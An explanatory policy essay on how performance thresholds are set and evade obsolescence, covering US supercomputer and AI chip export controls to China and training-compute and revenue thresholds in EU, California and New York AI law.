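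The computer industry based its case on the pegged tests. It said that if US companies could not sell current products abroad, foreign rivals would take the sales and spend the profits on research, and the US military, which increasingly bought commercial technology, would eventually suffer. This argument has some merit, but the immediate losses were small. China took about 3 percent of US exports of computers and components in 2004. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them.

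Supporters of tighter controls argued that a country with nuclear test data can replace some tests with simulations, which makes its progress harder to detect. They also argued that the government could not rely on buyers' promises about how they would use the machines, because more than 700 checks on computers in China were outstanding in early 2002. The State Department replied that weapons designers could do most of the same work on uncontrolled computers, only somewhat more slowly.

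### Clusters

The limits applied to individual computers, but a buyer could link many smaller ones into a cluster. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. When the president raised the Tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS in 2000, a buyer could therefore reach two and a half times that level without a license. One such cluster was at a research center in India, a Tier 3 country.

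Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in February 2000 that linking computers into clusters added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost and that the necessary software was widely available. The laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". In December 2000, GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective. A simpler way around the controls was to import a computer with four processor slots but only one processor, then fill the other slots with chips that needed no license.

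Clusters were imperfect substitutes for purpose-built parallel computers, performing up to about a third as well as the best of them by Livermore's estimate. Operating a cluster was harder than building it, because people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand without a vendor's software. Livermore noted that this extra labor might matter less in India and China, where skilled workers were plentiful and cheap. Some problems, including battlefield tasks that need an immediate answer, also do not divide well among separate machines.

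In 2002 the Commerce Department argued that if clusters had made the limits ineffective, as GAO had found, raising the limit to 190,000 gave buyers little they couldn't already get. GAO replied that clustering still meant less speed and more effort for buyers, and that the increase removed those drawbacks. Both points can be true, since a control that fails to stop a weapons program may still slow it down. The important question was how much the controls slowed anyone, and the Defense Department was divided. Its science and technology office thought clusters had made all the controls ineffective, while its intelligence agency thought countries of concern still faced significant obstacles.

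### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which it measured in weighted teraflops (WT). One teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. For a computer with n processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is how many trillion additions and multiplications a processor can perform each second on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, were typical of specialized supercomputers at the time.

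The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why APP gives vector machines more weight and excludes arithmetic on shorter numbers. Real programs came closer to the theoretical peak on vector machines, and the weights roughly reflected the difference. CTP had counted arithmetic on shorter numbers, which cheap chips performed for multimedia, and this overstated their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. AI chips later came to depend on such arithmetic, and the 2022 chip controls measure performance differently.

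The new license limit for Tier 3 was 0.75 WT. Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) shows how it worked. An ordinary AMD processor running at 2.6 GHz performs two operations per cycle, so its APP is 0.3 × 2.6 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors is rated at about 1.6 WT and needs a license. The same 1,024 processors in 256 four-processor servers linked by standard Ethernet cables are rated at only 0.006 WT, because the rules count a single server, however many are linked.

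The formula now accounted for clustering, which had let buyers get around earlier limits. Officials justified the 0.75 WT limit partly by pointing to Chinese clusters on the Top500 list as evidence of what China could already build. They had stopped trying to control total computing power and focused on specialized machines that few companies made. This was probably the most that a limit on individual computers could achieve, given how easily buyers could assemble ordinary parts. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the administration had again failed to address everything the 1998 act required.

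The change of formula also revealed older figures in the regulations. One passage still contained a 500 MTOPS figure that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. Another figure, for anti-terrorism controls, was 6 MTOPS, about the performance of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s, and the bureau converted it into the new unit without raising it. A fixed limit makes more sense for anti-terrorism controls, because a government that wants to allow almost no exports to a country has no reason to raise the limit as computers get faster.

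Raising the new limit could also be slow. The United States sets its computer limits with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The members agreed on a higher APP limit in December 2009, but Congress did not receive the president's report until February 7, 2011, according to the official summary in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The 60-day wait could not begin until then, so most of the delay came from the executive branch.

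## US limits on AI chip sales to China since 2022

US officials needed a new measure when they moved to restrict AI chips in 2022, because the computer limits of the 2000s were based on high-precision arithmetic, which matters little for AI. They also wanted a larger lead over China than before. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the old policy as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

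The sliding scale was a pegged baseline. Under a policy of staying two generations ahead, each new generation of US chips allows an older one to be exported, so the lead stays about the same. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead didn't specify a number, and taken literally it would mean selling China no chips at all. In practice, the Commerce Department set fixed limits close to the performance of a 2020 chip, and the gap between the best US chip and the best exportable one widened as US chips improved.

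### Two tests and a slower link

In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a license to sell China any AI chip that met two conditions. The chip's processing performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect, the link through which it exchanges data with other chips, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link hampers training, but the old computer limits did not cover link speed.

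Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had released its A100 in 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which the new rule counted as a processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It needed a license because it met the rule's thresholds for both processing performance and link speed. A chip that met only one did not need a license, so Nvidia slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processing performance unchanged, and sold this version in China as the A800. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing performance.

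The slower link was less of an obstacle than officials had hoped. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to keep the chips computing while data moved between them.

### The 2023 formula

The bureau revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the interconnect condition and kept the figure of 4,800, now under the name total processing performance (TPP):

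TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure already, so it is enough to multiply that by b. Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, as Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* reports:

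989.5 × 16 = 15,832

For the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, the advertised figure is 148 trillion:

148 × 16 = 2,368

Using shorter numbers does not change either result. At 8 bits the H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second, and 296 × 8 is also 2,368.

Manufacturers could easily have avoided a limit on TPP alone by dividing an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, for the buyer to connect. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 19.4, and a quarter of an H100 has the same density. To get under 5.92, a chip with a TPP of 3,958 would have to measure at least 669 square millimeters,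 which would make it far more expensive to produce. The density test does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, but a buyer would need about ten of them to match one H100.

The 2023 rule also required companies to notify the government before exporting certain chips just below the main limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The requirement started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, narrowly avoided this requirement too.

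The limit stayed at a TPP of 4,800, which put Sullivan's policy into effect without further decisions. That limit is 96 percent of the A100's TPP, 30 percent of the H100's and 13 percent of the B200's. The B200, a 2024 Nvidia chip, has a TPP of about 36,000.

### Why the H20 passed

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
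| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance but reads data from memory faster. Its link to other chips is more than twice as fast as the H800's, because the 2023 revision had removed the limit on link speed.

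This combination suits inference, the running of a finished model. To produce each new token of text for a single user, a chip has to read roughly the whole model from memory. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read it about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can be faster at this task. When a chip serves many users at once, it does more computation each time it reads the model, so processing performance matters more. Training also depends heavily on processing performance, and the H20 is much weaker than the H100 in this respect.

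In 2022 this looked like a sensible compromise, because officials mainly worried about training. Reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before answering, made inference more important. Developers also train these models by having them produce and grade huge numbers of answers, which is mostly inference. So TPP became a worse proxy for a chip's usefulness for AI, although neither the formula nor the limit had changed.

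### America's fourth-best chip

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025) that the Trump administration reversed the decision three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume sales.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying that China would get only the fourth-best American chip. He wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology and thought an inferior chip would be enough for that. In August, President Trump floated the similar idea of selling China a version of Nvidia's newest chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance.

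Both ideas tie the limit to US progress, as the sliding scale did, and a limit set this way can be very permissive. Half of the B200's TPP is 18,000, which is more than the H200's score and over seven times the H20's. A ranking is even less stable, because every older chip drops a place whenever Nvidia releases a new model. Nvidia also decides how many models to release and how much they differ in performance.

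In a July 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), called comparing the H20 with other American chips "the wrong comparison" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The controls exist to limit what China's military and AI companies can do, and a chip affects that only to the extent that it is better than what they could otherwise get. In Moolenaar's view, the H20 would help China substantially because it was better than Huawei's chips, even though it looks harmless next to the best US chip.

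This is a marginal-risk argument with Chinese production as the baseline. It addresses the right question, but the letter's supporting claims are weaker. Moolenaar wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, particularly in memory. Published estimates put the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 12,500, five times the H20's, and its memory bandwidth at about 3.2 terabytes per second. The H20 was clearly ahead only in memory. Moolenaar also credited H20s with enabling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but DeepSeek says it trained R1 on H800s.

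### The rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar's July letter proposed a limit pegged to "a slight technical improvement" over current Chinese chips. A second letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) in August developed this into a "rolling technical threshold". Each year US intelligence agencies would assess the most advanced chip that China can produce "at a commercially relevant scale". The Commerce Department would then allow exports of US chips up to marginally better than that one, using four measures: TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. For each measure i,

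Tᵢ = (1 + m) × Cᵢ

C is the Chinese chip's performance and m is the permitted margin. Moolenaar gave no value for m. If m were 10 percent and the Chinese chip were the Ascend 910C, two of the four limits would be as follows.

| | Ascend 910C (estimated) | Limit at 10% above | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,500 | 13,750 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

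The H200 exceeds both limits. The H20 is far below the limit on processing performance but above the limit on memory speed, and it is unclear from the letter whether a chip must meet both. If it must, the H20 would fail, but Nvidia could sell China a chip with almost six times the H20's processing performance as long as its memory was slow enough.

The phrase "at a commercially relevant scale" excludes chips that a laboratory can produce only in small numbers. A few excellent chips have no effect on a country's AI industry, and a limit based on them would be much too high. But applying the phrase requires a cutoff for how many chips count. The August letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, compared with about 14 million AI chips that US companies were deploying. If the cutoff is 100,000 a year, the 910C may well qualify. If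 it is 500,000, the reference has to be an older and slower chip, which lowers the export limit.

Under the proposal, the intelligence agencies would make the measurement, with at least medium confidence. They are better placed to do this than anyone else in the US government, but Huawei does not publish its output or the share of its chips that work. Companies also could not check an assessment based on secret sources. The merger threshold in US law, by contrast, moves by a published figure. A chip designer planning a product two years ahead would have to guess what the agencies will conclude about Huawei, though it could adjust an existing chip more quickly, as Nvidia did with the A800.

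A high estimate of Chinese chip quality would let Nvidia and its US rival AMD sell better chips to China, which would benefit both them and the Chinese AI companies that want to buy those chips. A reputation for excellent chips helps Huawei win customers, but under this rule it would also bring stronger American competitors into its home market. Officials who want to show that export controls are working have an incentive to prefer a low estimate of Huawei's output. An intelligence assessment would be more independent than the industry forecast behind the 2002 computer limit, but it would still face pressure.

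The proposal's two aims are also in tension. Moolenaar wanted to keep China dependent on US hardware and to limit its AI capabilities. A chip only slightly better than Huawei's adds little to those capabilities, but buyers also have little reason to choose it, especially if they fear that Washington will cut off the supply. Raising m makes the US chip more attractive to buyers because it performs better, but that also makes it more useful for Chinese AI.

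### A cap on the total

Even a well-chosen limit per chip does not cap the number of chips a buyer can link together, and AI chips are designed to be linked. Seven H20s together have a slightly higher TPP than one H200. In his July letter, Moolenaar estimated that about 4,550 H20s would have enough computing power to meet the US definition of a supercomputer. Buyers had got around the old limits on computers in the same way, by building clusters.

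The August letter therefore added a second limit to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". China's total AI computing power, counting both its own production and imports, should not exceed 10 percent of the US total. If U is the US total, D what China makes for itself and I what it imports, then

I ≤ 0.1 × U − D

Suppose the US total is 100 units and China has made 2, so China may import 8. If Chinese production rises to 6, the import allowance falls to 4. The per-chip limit would probably also rise, because China usually makes more chips as it gets better at making them. A Huawei breakthrough would then lead the United States to allow sales of better chips, but fewer of them.

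This weakens the incentive to exaggerate. Under the two rules together, a seller does best if officials believe that Huawei makes very good chips but only just enough of them to count as commercial scale. Overstating both quality and quantity raises one limit and tightens the other.

The cap is itself pegged to the United States, despite Moolenaar's complaint about American reference points. If the US total doubles from 100 units to 200, China's permitted total doubles from 10 to 20, even if 10 units were already enough to train a dangerous model. A relative cap makes sense if the goal is to preserve a relative advantage, but a concern about particular weapons or cyberattacks would call for a fixed limit, as the military-need test did for computers. The cap can also limit only exports. Once Chinese factories produce more than 10 percent of the US total, the export allowance is zero and the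 US government has no more exports to withhold.

The total is also hard to count because smuggled chips do not appear in sales records and Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. Moolenaar proposed applying the per-chip limit to rented chips but did not include them in the total.

The August letter was not quite fair in criticizing the Biden administration for paying too much attention to particular kinds of chips and too little to total computing power. The administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have given many countries a fixed allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. China had no allowance because officials expected to refuse its applications. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

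### The H200 decision

H20 sales never recovered as Nvidia had hoped. In August 2025 the company agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China, and Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, JD Supra reports.

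The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. The 2023 formula still determines which chips need a license, but officials now review applications for China case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit addresses the characteristic that had made the H20 valuable, though it is well above the H20's 4,000.

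Officials appear to have set the January limits to fit two existing chips. The MI325X scores 20,800, about 1 percent below the limit. Previously, Nvidia had designed the A800 and the H20 to fit under limits already in place. By the measure Moolenaar wanted, the H200 has about 27 percent more processing performance and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, which is hard to call marginal.

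The rule also limits quantities. An exporter has to show that the total TPP of a product sent to China will be no more than half of what it has shipped of the same product to US customers. If Nvidia has delivered 1 million H200s to US customers and 300,000 to China, it can send 200,000 more. A chip made only for China to stay below a threshold, as the H20 was, has no US sales and so an allowance of zero on this route. The allowance for the H200 will stop growing once US customers switch to newer models.

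This cap is much looser than Moolenaar's because it applies to each product separately and does not count Chinese production. If qualifying chips made up 30 percent of US computing power, exports alone could reach 15 percent of the US total without breaking the rule.

Other conditions protect US buyers and are meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them, a requirement similar to Moolenaar's request for priority access. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

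### The case for selling

The administration argued that limits written for one generation of chips should not be permanent. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a statement by Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the bureau: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology." By January 2026 the H200 was no longer near the frontier, with about 44 percent of the B200's TPP. Supervised sales would earn money for US companies and, the bureau said, still keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

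Nvidia argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Chinese developers who could not get Nvidia chips would write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei could spend the revenue on better chips and sell them to the rest of the world. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

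The strength of this argument depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, each H200 replaces a Huawei sale, and China's total computing power rises only a little. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, each H200 adds to China's total without reducing Huawei's sales. Moolenaar's evidence points to the second case, since controls on chipmaking equipment had restricted Huawei's production and Chinese companies wanted more chips than it could supply. Nvidia's point about software is stronger, because developers who have adapted to Huawei's chips may keep using them when production increases.

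Events in 2026 complicated both positions. The US government approved sales, but in July Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China began admitting the chips case by case in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). US licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By then Chinese-made chips were taking over the market. Huang could call this the loss Nvidia had warned about, but it also showed that US permission was not enough to win the market back, because the Chinese government was protecting its own chipmakers.

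Sales then picked up before stopping. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If these were all H200s at about $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips, with roughly half the combined TPP of the 200,000 Ascends that the Commerce Department projected for all of 2025. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

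### Limits in force in December 2026

Chinese companies could also use the restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centers abroad. The day before Kress spoke, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule to address this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a license to supply restricted chips to any data center in the world that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. The rule took effect on November 19 and also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

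"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data center or in several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. Because the threshold is fixed, it will take fewer chips to exceed it as chips get faster. A Chinese company could try to stay below it by renting 700 H200s in each of several unconnected centers. Splitting up the chips would hamper a large training run, which needs fast links among all its chips, but would matter much less for inference, because each center can serve its own users.

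| Rule | Limit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that need a license (2023) | TPP of 4,800, or TPP of 1,600 with density of 5.92 | fixed |
| Case-by-case review for China (January 2026) | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | fixed |
| Quantity of each product for China (January 2026) | half of the TPP shipped to US customers | pegged to US sales |
| Computing rented to companies from China and other embargoed countries (November 2026) | 12 million TPP per data center or linked group | fixed |

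None of these rules uses Moolenaar's peg to Chinese production. Most of their numbers are fixed, but case-by-case review leaves the outcome largely to officials, whose priorities can change quickly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. His bureau then announced the November restrictions and, unusually, said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

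Some members of Congress have tried to reduce that discretion. The SAFE CHIPS Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would freeze the limits for 30 months by making the Commerce Department refuse licenses for any chip more advanced than those China could already buy. After that, the department would have to brief Congress a month before changing the rules. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block individual chip sales, much as it can with arms sales. Neither bill would write a rolling threshold into law.

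## Training-compute and dollar thresholds in EU, California and New York law

Under the AI laws of the EU, California and New York, a developer's duties depend on how many operations it uses to train a model, and in the two states also on its revenue. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. The states use 10^26, a figure that first appeared in a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the total from the chips a developer uses:

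C = N × L × H × U

A training run's compute is the number of chips, multiplied by the seconds they run, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak they reach in practice. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. Passing the 10^26 threshold in California and New York law in the same time takes about 100,000 H100s.

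### The EU's presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic-risk models are mainly those whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This baseline is pegged to the frontier, and a company can't easily tell where the frontier is on a given day. The Act therefore also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can try to rebut this.

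The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or they learn that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main run starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute use, because later training can push the model over the threshold.

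A provider that wants to rebut the presumption bears the burden of proof and sends its arguments with the notification. Its evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also advises giving details such as the model's architecture and training data. It then assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at that time, considering, among other things, how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

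Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations when the largest runs use 5 × 10^26. It can argue for an exemption because the model is far behind the frontier, and the small margin over the threshold helps its case. The Commission does not exempt a highly capable model because it has filters or other safeguards, since it considers that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing.

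The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties stop applying when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Rebuttal therefore lets the law's scope follow the frontier even when the threshold stays fixed. However, it works one model at a time, and the provider has to make the case for each one. This is manageable when a few companies are near the threshold, but becomes a burden on providers and regulators when dozens are.

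The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the number of parameters, benchmark results and how many people and businesses use the model. The model's provider takes on the extra duties when it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

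### Amending the EU number

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Article 51 names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might require changing it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models. The Act's definition of the class supports raising it.

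*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models could pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The EU's Digital Omnibus package amended other parts of the Act that year but did not change the threshold. From August 2, the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines.

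Waiting to change the threshold has some benefit, since a company planning a training run wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes. But the Act sets no schedule for reviewing the threshold, so officials can keep it unchanged indefinitely without deciding that it is still right, as they can with the $10,000 cash threshold.

### What counts as training

A threshold measured in operations needs a rule for which operations count. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

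| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, such as evaluations and simulated attacks |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material that a model produces), including what the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a model learns from another's output |
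| | Failed experiments and research from which only people learn |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

The rule on synthetic data can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, a developer might have one 100-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of private text, then use the best 1 trillion as part of the training data for another model of the same size. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so generating the text took 2 × 10^24 operations. All of these count, including those used for the 9 trillion tokens the developer discarded. If the second model's own training uses 9 × 10^24 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^25.

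The EU guidelines require compute estimates to be accurate only to within 30 percent. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines also count every operation equally, regardless of how many bits each number has, whereas the US formula for AI chips multiplies operations by the number of bits. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may double the speed of a developer's chips, but it doesn't change the number of operations in a given training run.

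The Commission set a second, much lower threshold in the guidelines. It generally considers a model general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's basic duties, if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. But a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if training took 10^24 operations. An unusually versatile model can also qualify below 10^23.

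The Commission can revise this second number by publishing new guidelines. It already changed the number after a public consultation, when it decided that several of the small models it had used as examples came from academic or nonprofit research and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

### The one-third rule

Many companies further train existing models, but the Act does not specify when this makes them providers of new models. The Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb: a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25, so a modification using 8 × 10^24 falls below it and one using 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds it. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, the new version is too.

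A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. A fixed compute threshold would have allowed extensive changes to small models but only light changes to large ones. The baseline is therefore the model that the company starts from, so the rule, like marginal-risk comparisons, can miss changes that accumulate. Three unrelated companies could modify a model in turn, each adding 30 percent of the original compute, and none would become a provider even though together they had added 90 percent.

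The threshold of a third of the original compute is also high. The Commission expected few modifications to meet it at first and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company could probably make such a change with much less compute, for example by removing the model's safeguards, which takes little training.

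### From the executive order to SB 1047

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. Both thresholds applied only until the commerce secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order required the secretary to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted any replacements.

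California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. Until the end of 2026, the bill would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations. The $100 million threshold would have stayed in the statute and risen every year with California's consumer prices. The bill would also have covered certain modified models, using fixed thresholds of at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million for the modification instead of a proportion.

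Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law with no test of training cost. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a short report when they release such a model, with facts such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They must also notify the state of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

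The law imposes heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework and report the results of their risk assessments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures.

Neither number in SB 53 adjusts automatically. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions so that they keep covering frontier models and "well-resourced" developers. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

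Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that more models could pass the compute threshold as technology and investment advance, and presents the annual review as the remedy for this "scope creep". The review makes the thresholds harder to neglect, but the department can only recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass another bill to make them, and the history of the $50 billion bank threshold suggests that legislators would debate more than how to update the numbers.

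SB 53 also sets a less obvious baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives them too. This resembles a pre-AI baseline but has no cutoff date, so books and websites published in 2027 count as public sources, presumably even if their authors got the information from a model.

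### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act began with a different design from California's law but ended up close to it. At first it covered only models that met both a 10^26-operation threshold and a threshold of more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, JD Supra reports, and it counted a company as a "large developer" if it had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

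Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

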